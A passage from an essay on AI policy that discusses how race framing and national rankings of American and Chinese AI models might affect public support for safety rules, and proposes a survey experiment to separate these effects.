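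Race talk also doesn't have to come first in every case. A surprising result can revive an old fear, as DeepSeek did in January 2025, and a trusted measurement could calm one. The investors' response to a bad business rank suggests that the effect of reviving fear may be stronger, but they were judging a hypothetical investment and had no rival to worry about.

An experiment could separate the effect of a country's rank from the effect of describing AI development as a race. Researchers would give every participant the same description of American and Chinese AI models, but vary China's rank and whether the text described a race. They would then ask whether participants supported a safety rule that delayed new models. The Indian experiment suggests that a high rank for a rival would make people care more about their own country's place. But that experiment concerned business regulation, and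 its participants did not have to choose between a better rank and safety.
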